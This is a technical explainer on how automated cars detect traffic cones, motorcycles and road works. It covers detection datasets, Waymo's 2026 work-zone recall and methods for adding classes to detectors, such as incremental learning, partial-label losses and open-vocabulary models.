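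Tesla accounts for about 85% of all driver-assistance crash reports. If each of the five deaths had an 85% chance of involving a Tesla, there would be a 44% chance that all five did. This is only a rough check, because Tesla's share of reports may exceed its share of miles. Tesla learns of many crashes automatically from its cars, while other companies may rely on complaints and claims. NHTSA has warned against treating the data as statistically representative, according to CarExpert.

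With so few crashes, it also matters which ones count as motorcycle crashes. In 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot killed a Japanese motorcyclist who had stopped on an expressway after a fellow rider crashed. RideApart's *Tesla Autopilot May Have Caused Motorcyclist Death, New Lawsuit Says* reports that he was on foot, so the crash doesn't test whether the car could recognise a motorcycle in traffic.

Even an accurate crash rate for driver assistance would measure the system and its driver together. Phil Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, makes this objection to Tesla's own safety figures in *Tesla that killed a motorcyclist near Seattle* (Krisher, 2024). A low rate could mean that the software rarely misses motorcycles, or that drivers usually step in when it does.

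Robotaxis avoid that problem because nobody is supervising from the driver's seat. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer motorcycle crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. The comparison accounts for distance, but the company produced it, and it covers injuries of any severity, so it is weak evidence about deaths. Waymo's cars also use lidar and radar and operate only in selected areas, so the result can't be applied to camera-only driver assistance on a motorway at night.

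## Traffic cones and road works

To get past road works safely, a car has to detect the cones, connect them into a boundary and recognize that the boundary closes a lane. COCO has no label for traffic cones, and adding one to a detector's label set helps only with detection.

Suppose workers close the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway carriageway. They place 13 cones, 10 metres apart, in a slanting line called a taper, which crosses the 3.6-metre-wide lane over 120 metres. After the taper, a cone stands every 20 metres along the line between the closed lane and the open one. The workers are a few hundred metres further on.

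| Task | Correct result | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cones | 13 cones in the right places | the software misses a small or fallen cone |
| Joining them | one line from the edge of the road to the lane line | a missed cone splits the line in two |
| Understanding the closure | the right-hand lane is closed until the cones end | the software treats the cones as separate obstacles with free road between them |

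A car can detect every cone and still end up in the closed lane, but this is unlikely at the taper. A 2-metre-wide car that drove straight on in the middle of the lane would hit seven cones, so even software that only avoids obstacles would probably steer into the open lane.

Past the taper, nothing stops that software from steering into the closed lane, which is empty tarmac with wide gaps between the cones. A car of width w that crosses a line of cones at an angle θ takes up a length of w / sin θ along the line. A 2-metre-wide car therefore fits through a 20-metre gap at any angle above about 6 degrees. At that angle and 50 km/h, the car moves sideways at about 1.4 metres per second, as in an ordinary lane change. If a lorry brakes ahead, the software may use the empty lane to go around it.

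### Detectors before and after training on road works

*ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of 7,416 images of road works in 18 US cities. The researchers took about a third of the images in Pittsburgh, using a phone mounted in a car, and found the rest in a public collection of road-inspection videos. Their annotators outlined 15 kinds of object, including cones, drums, barriers, arrow boards, workers and temporary signs. Nearly all the images show daytime scenes in good weather.

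The researchers tested two open-vocabulary models, OpenSeeD and Detic, without further training, and compared them with Mask R-CNN, a closed-vocabulary design they trained on ROADWork. *WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle and colleagues, 2026) later trained a newer design, Mask DINO, on the same data, with and without extra images from a driving simulator. The scores compare predicted outlines, not boxes, with the annotators' outlines.

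| Model | Trained on | AP | AP at IoU 0.5 | AP, small objects | AP, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSeeD | general images | 2.9 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Detic | general images | 4.2 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | ROADWork | 29.9 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 43.8 |
| Mask DINO | ROADWork | 38.0 | 55.7 | 19.2 | 51.3 |
| Mask DINO | ROADWork and simulated images | 43.2 | 59.7 | 21.0 | 47.5 |

Training on images of road works clearly helps, but the general models may be able to detect cones despite their low scores. Each score is an average over all the classes, including some whose names rarely appear in ordinary captions, such as "tubular marker" and "vertical panel". Mask R-CNN was trained on thousands of examples of what the annotators meant by these names, while the general models were given only the names.

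Ghosh and colleagues also used Detic to help build the dataset. They ran it on their own photographs to find cones, drums, vehicles and traffic signs. They kept its outlines as a starting point but discarded its class names because so many were wrong.

Both general models are also several years old. Xie and colleagues listed them as baselines in October 2026, along with a third model, OMG-LLaVA, which scored 0.2, but they copied all three results from the ROADWork researchers and did not test current models. The best open-vocabulary models today may do much better, given how much such models have improved on other unusual objects.

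Cones seem to be among the easier objects to recognise in a new place. Ghosh and colleagues trained detectors on images from some cities and adapted them to others. At an IoU of 0.5, the adapted detectors had a lower AP than detectors trained on all the cities, by 5.4 points for cones, 12.6 for drums and 20.7 for vertical panels. Cones look much the same across the United States, while the designs of other equipment vary from city to city.

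### What a simulator leaves out

Road works are rare in ordinary driving data, so Xie and colleagues built more than 100 models of signs, cones, barriers and other equipment for the CARLA driving simulator. They matched the designs to the rules of six regions. Temporary lane lines, for example, are white or yellow in the United States but yellow in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

Mask DINO scored 5.7 on the real images in ROADWork when trained only on the simulated images, compared with 38.0 when trained on real ones. One reason for the low score is that the simulator had no models of work vehicles, such as cement mixers, so the detector had no examples of that class. Xie and colleagues also point to the many improvised and site-specific signs missing from their catalogue.

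When Xie and colleagues combined real and simulated images, Mask DINO's overall score rose by 5.1 points, but its score on large objects fell by 3.7. Mask R-CNN showed the same pattern. The researchers attribute the drop to the missing work vehicles, which make up a disproportionate share of the large objects in ROADWork. This is plausible, but separate scores for work vehicles would be needed to confirm it.

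Mask R-CNN's overall gain of 5.3 points should also be treated with some caution, because it is unusual for an overall gain to be larger than the gain in every size group. The model gained 2.5 points on small objects and 1.0 on medium ones, and lost 3.2 on large ones.

The other half of WorkIng consists of real recordings from 32 kilometres of driving through one set of motorway works in Germany, by day and by night. Its annotators drew 227,399 three-dimensional boxes in nine classes. "Barrier" is the only class for road-work equipment, so the results don't show how well a detector finds cones in particular.

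A lidar detector had an AP of 0.86 on barriers by day and 0.92 by night, while a camera-only detector had 0.39 and 0.30. A detection counts only if its position in space is right, so a camera detector can recognise a barrier but get no credit because it misjudged the distance. Misjudging the distance is still a serious error when the barrier marks the edge of the lane.

Ordinary driving data were a poor substitute for recordings of road works. When Xie and colleagues trained the lidar detector on a general dataset with similar sensors, its daytime mAP on the road works was 0.45, compared with 0.76 after training on the road-work recordings. The comparison favours the detector trained on road works, because its training and test recordings came from the same stretch of motorway.

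### Joining cones into a boundary

*Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Wullrich, Steinke and Goehring, 2026) describes a system developed in Berlin that combines a YOLO detector with lidar on a research car. It is meant to outline a construction site from the separate objects it detects. The team's own recordings contained over 10,500 labelled objects but only 89 cones, because German road crews use cones mainly for short-lived incidents. They therefore trained the detector first on an adapted version of ROADWork with over 18,500 cones, then on the German images.

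The researchers trained six versions of the detector on different parts of the data and tested them all on the same images, which contained only ten cones. On average, the versions found 95% of the cones, and none reported a cone that wasn't there. Five versions found all ten, and one missed three cones behind a mesh fence. A perfect result on ten cones is weak evidence, because a detector that finds only 74% of cones would still find all ten about 5% of the time.

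False reports were a bigger problem at first. Only a tenth of the images in the early training data were background images, meaning images with no road-work objects. The researchers ran the detector on about 20 hours of driving, checked roughly 100,000 frames by hand and collected more than 3,200 in which it had made mistakes. They used these to raise the share of background images to over 60%. False reports fell by more than 80% and missed objects by a quarter. The background images helped because they really contained no road-work objects, unlike COCO photographs with unlabelled cones.

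The system builds a boundary by joining nearby objects. German crews usually place vertical panels (upright striped boards) about 10 metres apart, so the system joins two panels if they are at most 12 metres apart. If it misses one panel, the gap grows to about 20 metres and the boundary breaks.

Under this rule, the taper of 13 cones would stay a single line only if the detector found all 11 cones between the two ends. If it has a 95% chance of finding each cone, independently of the others, the chance of an unbroken line in a single frame is 0.95¹¹, or 57%. At 75%, roughly the recall that Wullrich and colleagues report for barriers and left-facing panels, the chance is 4%. Their system reduces this problem by storing objects from earlier frames and merging sites that turn out to share an object.

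A longer joining distance would bridge more gaps, but it would also connect objects that don't belong together. The system already makes this mistake on bends, where it sometimes joins panels on opposite sides of the road, producing a false barrier across the car's lane.

The system maps an object only if the camera's box matches a lidar outline, and the car's low-resolution lidar detects cones only at very short range. The boundary can therefore leave out a cone that the camera has correctly detected. Wullrich and colleagues say that only better sensors would solve this.

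On eleven construction sites, the system placed the measured points an average of 0.32 metres from their true positions. That is accurate enough to map a site, but the system tracks objects only within 50 metres, and a car at 100 km/h needs 69 metres to stop with the delay and braking assumed earlier.

### Understanding what the boundary means

A cone may be stacked in a car park, protect a parked van or separate two streams of moving traffic, so it doesn't always mark a closed lane. Ghosh and colleagues define a work zone as activity on the road that changes the layout and therefore the traffic rules. They chose all their images for road-work objects or scenes, but only about 80% showed an active work zone by this definition.

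They also tried a simple automatic rule that counted an image as a work zone if it contained at least three road-work objects of at least two kinds, covering at least a tenth of the picture. Using objects detected by Mask R-CNN, the rule picked out 411 images in BDD100K, 85% of which showed work zones. Using Detic, it picked out 32, of which 52% showed work zones. The rule is useful for searching a large collection, but it would reject the taper in the example because a line of cones contains only one kind of object.

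At some closures, what a car should do depends on details that a list of detected objects leaves out. In one ROADWork sequence, a worker holds up a "STOP" sign, then turns it to "SLOW" when the road is clear. A detector could report the same worker and temporary sign in both frames, even though the car should wait at "STOP" and drive on at "SLOW".

Reading signs is harder than finding them. Ghosh and colleagues ran existing text-reading software on the temporary signs. It read 56% of words correctly, but only 13% on signs smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. Cropping out each sign and doubling its size raised the figure for small signs to 35%. Small signs are usually far away, so the software reads signs least accurately while the car still has plenty of time to react.

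The researchers also had models that combine vision and language describe each scene. LLaVA, an open model, scored 9.9 out of 100 on a measure of whether a description contains the right objects and relationships. Training on ROADWork raised the score to 42.7, but the descriptions still included things that weren't there. Giving the model the output of the road-work detector raised the score to 46.6 and reduced these errors.

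A more direct test is whether a model can predict where a human driver would go. A model trained on ROADWork placed 54% of its predicted destinations within half a degree of the human driver's, as seen from the camera. In this test, a model can earn some credit for understanding the layout without naming every object, but a human driver's route isn't always the only safe one.

Xie and colleagues tested two planning systems on their motorway recordings. They measured the collision rate, the share of frames in which the planned path overlaps a labelled object. Adding simulated road works to the training data cut the daytime rate of one system, UniAD, from 2.14% to 1.17%. However, a path that passes between two cones into a closed lane does not count as a collision, because it overlaps no object. The researchers also measured the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path,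 which would reveal such an error.

### Waymo's recall of June 2026

Waymo's robotaxis made this kind of error on American freeways in 2026. They entered freeway work zones 13 times on three days in April and May, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that no collisions or injuries resulted. The recall covered all 3,871 Waymo vehicles able to drive on freeways without a human driver.

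The table also includes later dates from *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Engadget, 2026) and *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into planned work zones |
| 18 May | seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
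| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software on all its driverless-capable cars |
| 29 July | public freeway rides resume, starting in Phoenix |
| 5 November | three cars enter a closure on US 101 near Burlingame, California |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

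Waymo gave the cause as "failing to recognize the construction zone", "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. Neither is a missing label for cones. The report doesn't break down the Bay Area entries by cause.

A passenger's account fits the second explanation. Elliot Slade was riding along Highway 101 when the car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away", according to ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). Slade told The Washington Times (2026) that the car began "freaking out" where the lanes merged. The car may have been avoiding a hazard such as merging traffic, but a passenger can't see how its software assessed that risk.

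The cars may well have detected the cones as obstacles. If cones stand 20 metres apart and a 2-metre-wide car crosses the line at 10 degrees without detecting them, it has about a 58% chance of hitting one. The chance that seven such cars would all miss the cones is about 1 in 400, and lower still at shallower angles. This estimate is rough because the actual spacing is unknown and brushing a cone might not have counted as a collision.

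Waymo hasn't published how its software weighs one hazard against another, but a simple model separates the two causes. Let p be the software's estimate of the probability that the next lane is closed, C the cost it assigns to driving in a closed lane, and H the cost of staying where it is, for example behind a braking lorry. The car changes lane if:

p × C < H

If H is 10 and C is 8, the car will enter the closed lane even when it is certain that the lane is closed, so better recognition of cones would not keep it out. If H is still 10 but C is 100, the car enters only when p is below 10%, so a car that enters must have failed to recognise the closure.

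As a remedy, Waymo improved its cars' recognition of freeway work zones and gave these zones higher priority relative to other hazards. The cars also now slow down when they detect that they may already be in one. Staff check for planned closures in advance and can give more remote help to a car that enters a work zone.

Advance checks depend on accurate records. Wullrich and colleagues compared their eleven sites in Berlin with the city's official map, which listed nine of them but showed none with its true location and extent. Some entries were off by about half a block, and one site appeared on the map about five months after the test car had recorded it. American records may be better, but a car would still need to recognise closures missing from the map.

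### Further entries after the fix

When Waymo resumed freeway service, it said the service would include construction areas, according to Gizmodo. Just over three months later, three of its cars entered the closure near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

Popa reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway operations an imminent hazard to public safety. The department's restriction will stay until Waymo provides enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets but kept operating on ordinary streets. The company said the encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions.

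Every driverless-capable car had the recall software by the end of June, so the fix did not prevent the November entries. It may still have made entries rarer, but outsiders can't judge that without knowing how many work zones the cars passed before and after the update. Waymo also hasn't explained the November entries in enough detail to tell whether the cars failed to recognise the closure or recognised it and gave it too little weight.

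Waymo's cars have entered work zones despite having lidar and radar as well as cameras, which is evidence that extra sensors don't guarantee a correct response to cones. A camera-only car might still have done worse, because it might have missed the cones altogether.

### Robotaxis that stopped instead

Earlier incidents with cones mostly involved robotaxis that failed to move. In May 2021, a Waymo car carrying a passenger got stuck at a coned-off lane in Chandler, Arizona, and blocked traffic. It moved off and stopped again before Waymo's staff could take over. Waymo said its remote staff had given the car incorrect guidance.

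In July 2023, protesters in San Francisco found they could immobilise Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by placing a traffic cone on the bonnet. A car can't drive around an object that moves with it, so the cars usually waited until someone removed the cone. Stopping was a reasonable response to an unexplained object directly in front of the sensors, but it left cars blocking the street.

A road closure could have the same effect without anyone interfering. In April 2024, seven Waymo cars returning to a San Francisco depot came to a closed road (The Washington Times, 2024). The only way around was by freeway, which they weren't allowed to use without a human driver. They pulled away from the closure and stopped, blocking other drivers, and Waymo took about half an hour to clear the road.

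In the model above, a very high C makes the car stop too readily. If C is 1,000 and H is 10, the car won't enter any lane that it estimates has more than a 1% chance of being closed, which at road works may be every lane. A developer can reduce wrong entries by raising C, but unless recognition also improves, the car will get stuck more often. On a freeway, a car stopped in a live lane is a serious hazard.

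### The danger to people at road works

Road works are dangerous even with human drivers. Ghosh and colleagues cite 954 deaths in US work zones in 2021, 63% more than in 2010, and Wullrich and colleagues cite 891 deaths and 37,701 injuries in 2022. These totals include drivers and passengers as well as road workers. Humans were driving in nearly all of these crashes, so the figures don't measure how well automated cars handle road works.

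Workers in a closed lane get much of their protection from cars staying out of it. A car that passes the cones at 90 km/h reaches a worker 100 metres further on in 4 seconds. With the same delay and braking as before, it needs 57 metres to stop, so it can still avoid a collision if it detects the worker promptly. If the car had recognised the closure, it would have stayed out of the lane, and the worker's safety would not have depended on the detector finding a person who may be crouching behind equipment.

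Driver-assistance systems have also been involved in crashes at places marked with cones. When NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, it listed 11 crashes in which Teslas had approached emergency scenes with Autopilot or adaptive cruise control on and hit vehicles there. Responders had marked some scenes with cones, flares or an illuminated arrow board. The crashes are little evidence of whether the software could recognise a cone, because the scenes were not road works and the investigation focused on driver attention.

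## Ways to close the gap and what they cost

The most direct way to make a detector report traffic cones is to add a cone class and train the detector on images with labelled cones. Developers can also reuse labels from other datasets, switch to a detector that accepts object names as text, or make the car respond to anything solid in its path.

### Adding a class to a COCO detector

Empirisch Tech, an AI company in Vienna, extended YOLOX, a family of COCO detectors, from 80 classes to 81 by adding an output for traffic cones. It started from the pretrained models and trained them on COCO's training photographs and about 30,000 images of cones. The company published the results for the medium model in *YOLOX-Pylon-M* and for the large model in *YOLOX-Pylon-L*.

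| Model | mAP on COCO's 80 classes, before | After | AP on cones | mAP on all 81 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 46.9 | 46.8 | 77.5 | 47.2 |
| Large | 49.7 | 48.5 | 78.6 | 48.9 |

The medium model's accuracy on the old classes barely fell, while the large model's fell by 1.2 points. The medium model's overall mAP rose only because cones score above the average of the other classes: (80 × 46.8 + 77.5) / 81 = 47.2. An extra output adds almost no computing time, so the main requirements are the cone images and the retraining.

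The company measured the cone scores on cone images that it kept out of training. It doesn't say how many there are or where they came from, so it is hard to tell how difficult they are. On the medium model, cones score higher than every COCO class, including fire hydrants (74.2), cars (56.4) and motorcycles (48.9). Cones are rigid and look much alike, which should make them easy to detect. But the score would also be high if the test images came from the same places as the training images, or if most of the cones were close to the camera.

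A car has to detect cones while they still look small. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 70 km/h needs 37 metres to stop. At that distance, a cone 0.4 metres wide and 0.75 metres high is about 6 pixels wide and 11 high in a 640-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 60-degree field of view. Across all classes, the medium model's AP on small objects is only 29.0. Empirisch Tech recommends testing the models with the cameras that will supply their images, and a carmaker would need to do this with images from moving cars.

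### How a detector forgets its old classes

Training on the cone images alone would be quicker, but the detector would then lose the ability to detect its old classes. Younes, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) measured this loss in *Detection of Autonomous Shuttles in Urban Traffic Images Using Adaptive Residual Context*, where they added a class for driverless shuttles to a COCO-trained YOLO11. They had 3,120 images, many from fixed traffic cameras, and compared several ways of preserving the detector's performance on the old classes.

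| Training method | Protection for the old classes | mAP on shuttles | mAP on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 0.0 | 63.7 |
| Fine-tuning on shuttles | none | 47.4 | 0.0 |
| Joint training | COCO images stay in the training data | 47.6 | 60.2 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | a penalty for changing weights that matter to the old classes | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| Learning without forgetting | the new model learns to reproduce the old one's outputs | 46.8 | 59.0 |
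| ARC, their own design | the old output layers stay fixed and a new branch learns shuttles | 47.3 | 62.6 |

The score of zero after plain fine-tuning may exaggerate how much the network forgot. Developers who fine-tune on one class usually replace the 80 old outputs with a single new one. A detector without a car output scores zero on cars even if its features still respond to them.

ARC lost the least of the old performance, but one of its rules could delete correct cone detections. The rule discards a detection from the new branch if the old branch detects a different object in the same place with high confidence, as it might if it mistook a cone for a fire hydrant.

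In *CL3DOD*, Khan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found that a detector severely forgot its old classes even though it still had outputs for them. They trained a lidar detector on nuScenes in three stages, each with labels only for that stage's classes. The table shows the mAP for each group of classes after the last stage.

| Training method | Car, trailer, construction vehicle | Bus, truck, pedestrian | Motorcycle, bicycle, traffic cone, barrier |
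|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.4 |
| CL3DOD | 43.9 | 66.7 | 55.7 |
| All classes at once | 50.5 | 71.7 | 64.3 |

With plain fine-tuning, mAP on the first group fell from 46.3 to 8.2 after the second stage and to zero after the third. Cars still appeared in the later training scenes, but without labels, so the detector learned to treat them as background, just as a COCO detector learns to ignore cones. *Better Matching, Less Forgetting* (2026) calls this "background shift".

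CL3DOD fills in the missing labels for old objects with a frozen copy of the detector from the previous stage. It keeps the copy's confident predictions unless they overlap a new human label. The new detector also learns to reproduce the copy's class scores. This prevented most of the forgetting on nuScenes, but the detector still scored almost nine points lower on motorcycles, cones and the other classes added later than when it learned all classes at once. The method worked less well on KITTI, where AP on the easiest cars, pedestrians and cyclists fell from 79.0 to 66.2.

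Another common protection is replay, in which the developer keeps some of the old images and mixes them into the new training data. *Teach YOLO to Remember* (2025) tested replay on a small YOLOv8 model that started with 40 COCO classes and gained ten more at a time. Replay raised the average mAP on old classes from 16.8 to 25.1 and barely changed the score on new ones. But it doesn't add the missing labels. *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) points out that objects from old classes still count as background in the new images, and *Index-Aligned Query Distillation for Transformer-based Incremental Object Detection* (2025) notes that the old images also have no labels for the new classes.

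Protecting the old classes too strongly can also prevent the detector from learning new ones. In *Incremental Learning of Object Detectors without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2017), a detector that learned ten Pascal VOC classes and then ten more reached an mAP of 63.1, compared with 69.8 for one that learned all 20 together. When the researchers gave more weight to reproducing the old outputs, the detector had trouble learning the new classes.

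### Combining datasets that label different things

Joint training can give a detector contradictory labels for the same kind of object. If a developer combines COCO, which labels people but not cones, with a road-works dataset that labels cones but not people, the cones in COCO's photographs count as background, and so do the people in the road-works images. Empirisch Tech's mixture may have this problem, since the company doesn't mention adding cone labels to COCO or labels for COCO's classes to the cone images.

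A partial-label loss avoids treating an unlabelled object as definite background. Zhao, Schulter and colleagues (2020), in *Object Detection with a Unified Label Space from Multiple Datasets*, use the fact that annotators did look for some of the classes in each image. If a candidate box in a COCO photograph matches no label, it shouldn't contain a person or a car, but it could contain a cone or nothing. The loss therefore adds up the probabilities of all the answers that remain possible:

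L = −ln(p_cone + p_background)

If the detector gives the box a probability of 0.6 for cone, 0.3 for background and 0.1 for everything else, the ordinary loss is −ln(0.3) = 1.20, and training lowers the cone probability. The partial-label loss is −ln(0.6 + 0.3) = 0.11, and training lowers only the 0.1 for classes that the annotators ruled out.

This loss does not indicate whether the box holds a cone, so it teaches the detector little about cones. Zhao and colleagues compared it with pseudo-labels, which are labels made by a model. They trained a separate detector on each dataset and used it to label the classes that were unlabeled in the others. For the test, they combined Pascal VOC with a version of COCO without the labels for VOC's 20 classes, and measured mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

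| Method | The 20 classes in COCO photographs | All classes in a mixed test set |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-label loss, sum with an extra term | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Partial-label loss, maximum instead of sum | 36.1 | 44.6 |
| Machine-made labels | 62.2 | 52.2 |

The middle column most closely matches the problem of cones in COCO, because it covers objects that appear in the photographs but aren't labeled. Machine-made labels raised the score in that column by more than 20 points.

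For every 1,000 real objects with missing labels, the labelling detector found about 700 but also produced about 1,700 false labels. Keeping only confident labels reduced the false ones to about 100, but also reduced the number of real objects found to 400. Zhao and colleagues therefore left uncertain boxes out of the loss, which is similar to using the ignore regions described earlier. A detector that has learned cones only from close-up photographs would probably miss many distant cones in the other dataset, and training would continue to treat those as background.

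A simpler option is to train each class only on datasets that label it. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) describes a driving model trained on the nuScenes and OpenScene datasets. Both label cones and barriers, but only OpenScene labels construction-zone signs, so nuScenes images aren't used to train that class. This keeps unlabeled signs in nuScenes from being treated as background, but the model also gets no nuScenes examples of things that only look like such signs.

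Datasets can also differ in how they label the classes they share. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (Kennerlev, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person on a bicycle, who is marked with two boxes in Cityscapes but one in Waymo and nuImages. The nuImages class for police vehicles includes both cars and motorcycles. The paper's method, LAT, trains a detector on each dataset, then trains another model to translate the other datasets' labels into the style of the one the developer wants to use.

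With 3,000 images from each dataset, LAT raised AP from 55.2 to 59.6 on Cityscapes, from 39.2 to 41.5 on nuImages and from 44.6 to 47.9 on Waymo. It helps a developer who has too few images, but it can't add classes to the chosen list, so a detector trained on Waymo-style labels would still label a motorcycle as a "vehicle".

Machine-made labels can also adapt a detector to a new camera or lidar position. Finkbeiner, Buettner and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer*, used several detectors trained on car data to label 941 lidar frames recorded from a bicycle in Munich. They fine-tuned four detectors on these labels without correcting any by hand, and mAP rose by 13.7 to 23.4 points. All four were then more accurate than the labels. For cyclists, the labels had an AP of 60.2 and the detectors reached 73.5 to 77.7.

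The test set had only 86 frames from three scenes, so the exact gains are uncertain. The labels also missed cyclists more often than any other class. An older version of the labelling software had dropped cyclists entirely, which would have trained the detectors to ignore them. The method also relies on existing detectors, so it can label cyclists or cones in new data only if at least one of those detectors already recognises them.

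### Naming objects in a text prompt

An open-vocabulary detector can learn from captioned pictures on the internet, which cover far more kinds of object than any driving dataset labels. OWLv2, one of the best-known models, has one network for images and another for text. The image network divides the picture into patches and produces a box and an embedding (a list of numbers) for each patch. The text network turns each prompt into an embedding of the same length. The model was trained on over 10 billion image-text pairs to give matching pictures and words similar embeddings.

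The detector compares each box with each prompt, typically by multiplying their embeddings number by number and adding the products. As a simplified example, a box around a cone might have the embedding (0.8, 0.6), though real embeddings have hundreds of numbers.

| Prompt | Text embedding | Similarity to the box |
|---|---|---|
| "traffic cone" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| "fire hydrant" | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.80 + 0.00 = 0.80 |
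| "car" | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.48 + 0.48 = 0.00 |

An open-vocabulary detector can still have a coverage gap if the developer leaves a name off the prompt list, but the developer can close it by adding the name instead of retraining the model. Without "traffic cone" on the list, for example, the best match for a cone is "fire hydrant" at 0.80. *OOVDet* (2026) reports that when an object was missing from the prompt list, a standard open-vocabulary model often labeled it with one of the listed names with high confidence.

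A very long prompt list only partly solves the problem, because it gives the detector more names to confuse. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested five models on aerial photographs with 80 classes. The best, OWLv2, reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of only 27.6%. Cutting the list from 80 names to an average of 3.2 improved results 15-fold, while adding synonyms or words about the setting made little difference. Aerial photographs look very different from road scenes, so the scores themselves don't carry over to cars. A car also can't safely use such a short list, because nobody can know in advance which objects it will meet.

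The wording of a prompt can still affect the results. *SearchAD*, which presents a collection of rare road objects, reports that long descriptions led Grounding DINO to detect objects that matched only part of the description, and that a single precise keyword worked best.

Results on road objects are mixed, and some are hard to interpret. Older open-vocabulary models scored far below detectors trained for the task on road works. *3D Open-Vocabulary Detection via Visual Alignment and Generative Captions* (2026) argues that most earlier results on nuScenes depended heavily on how well each system placed its boxes in space. A low score can therefore mean the model recognised a motorcycle but misjudged its position. *Open-Vocabulary BEV Segmentation with 3D-Aware Geometric Constraints* (2026) uses a common test that withholds all nuScenes labels for trucks, buses and motorcycles. Captions often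 mention these vehicles, so a model that passes may still fail on objects that people rarely photograph or describe.

### FOMO-3D and rare classes

Open-vocabulary models can also help a closed-vocabulary detector with classes that have labels but few examples. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) combines lidar with OWLv2, which finds objects in camera images, and Metric3D, which estimates the distance of every pixel in an image. The system uses the estimated distances and the lidar points to place OWLv2's objects in three dimensions. It then merges them with objects found by lidar alone and refines the boxes and class names.

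The researchers tested FOMO-3D on 18 nuScenes classes and compared it with MMLF, the best earlier method for rare objects, which also uses lidar and cameras.

| nuScenes classes | mAP of MMLF | mAP of FOMO-3D |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 51.4 | 54.6 |
| Rare classes | 20.0 | 27.6 |
| Motorcycle | 75.9 | 80.2 |
| Construction worker | 55.9 | 60.2 |
| Child | 8.8 | 29.8 |
| Objects people push or pull | 58.1 | 50.0 |

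On a private motorway dataset with objects up to 230 metres away, the score for cones rose from 82.6 with lidar alone to 88.9. The score for people, who are rare on motorways, rose from 58.4 to 68.7.

Most of the gain on rare classes came from OWLv2's broad training rather than from adding a camera. Replacing OWLv2 with a detector trained only on driving images lowered the score for rare classes from 27.6 to 12.2. But OWLv2 doesn't always separate classes the way the dataset does. For example, it can confuse trucks with trailers because internet captions often describe them similarly.

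FOMO-3D still reports only the classes on its list, and it is too slow to run in a moving car. Six cameras that each take ten pictures a second produce 60 images a second, which leaves about 17 milliseconds per image if one processor handles them in turn. The medium YOLOX model with the cone class takes about 2.6 milliseconds per image on an A100, a powerful data-centre chip. OWLv2 and Metric3D are much larger, and FOMO-3D runs both on every camera image.

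Some of the computation in open-vocabulary detection is avoidable. If the prompt list is fixed, OWLv2 can compute the text embeddings once and store them. Grounding DINO mixes text and image features as it works, so it must repeat more of the computation for each new prompt. The FOMO-3D paper suggests using its system to label recorded data, or training a smaller model to imitate the large ones. The smaller model could run in the car, but a developer would have to test how much of the gain on rare classes it kept.

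### Reporting an object as unknown

A detector with an "unknown" output could in principle report a mattress or a cone even if neither was labeled in its training data. Bunel and colleagues designed ADOS to do this by combining the box-fit score and the drivable-surface check described earlier.

For the surface check, ADOS learns to estimate the share of drivable pixels in a strip around the lower third of the box. If 80 of the 100 pixels around the foot of a cone are road, the score is 0.8. When the main classifier labels a box as background, ADOS reports it as unknown if the surface score is above 0.4 and the box-fit score is above 0.5. It reports at most ten of these boxes per image. The rule excludes signs on walls and objects on balconies, but it could also exclude a cable hanging across the road.

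ADOS found 8% of the unknown objects in CODA, and its mAP on COCO's classes was 0.24, compared with 0.43 for the original Faster R-CNN. The researchers had fine-tuned ADOS on simulated scenes to teach it the surface check, and it stopped proposing boxes for classes that the simulator lacked. They say ADOS isn't yet good enough for safety-critical systems.

Even a reliable "unknown" label gives the rest of the software little information about how to respond. *VOLA* (2026) mentions rare hazards such as a mattress, a loose tyre and a deer, and the car should respond differently to each. VOLA therefore predicts properties that matter for driving instead of names. This could help with objects that nobody has listed, but developers would have to choose the properties in advance and train the model to recognise them.

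### Stopping for solid objects without naming them

A car can also detect obstacles from geometry. With lidar, the software can estimate the road surface and mark any group of points that rises above it, whatever the object is.

An occupancy grid combines such measurements over time. It divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates the probability that each contains something solid. Suppose a cell starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and the probability of a lidar return from it is 0.7 if it is occupied and 0.3 if it is empty. Each return multiplies the odds by 0.7 / 0.3, so three independent returns raise them to (0.7 / 0.3)³ = 12.7, or a probability of 93%. A beam that passes through the cell lowers the odds. The calculation uses no class names, though some newer networks also assign a class to each occupied cell, which brings back a label list.

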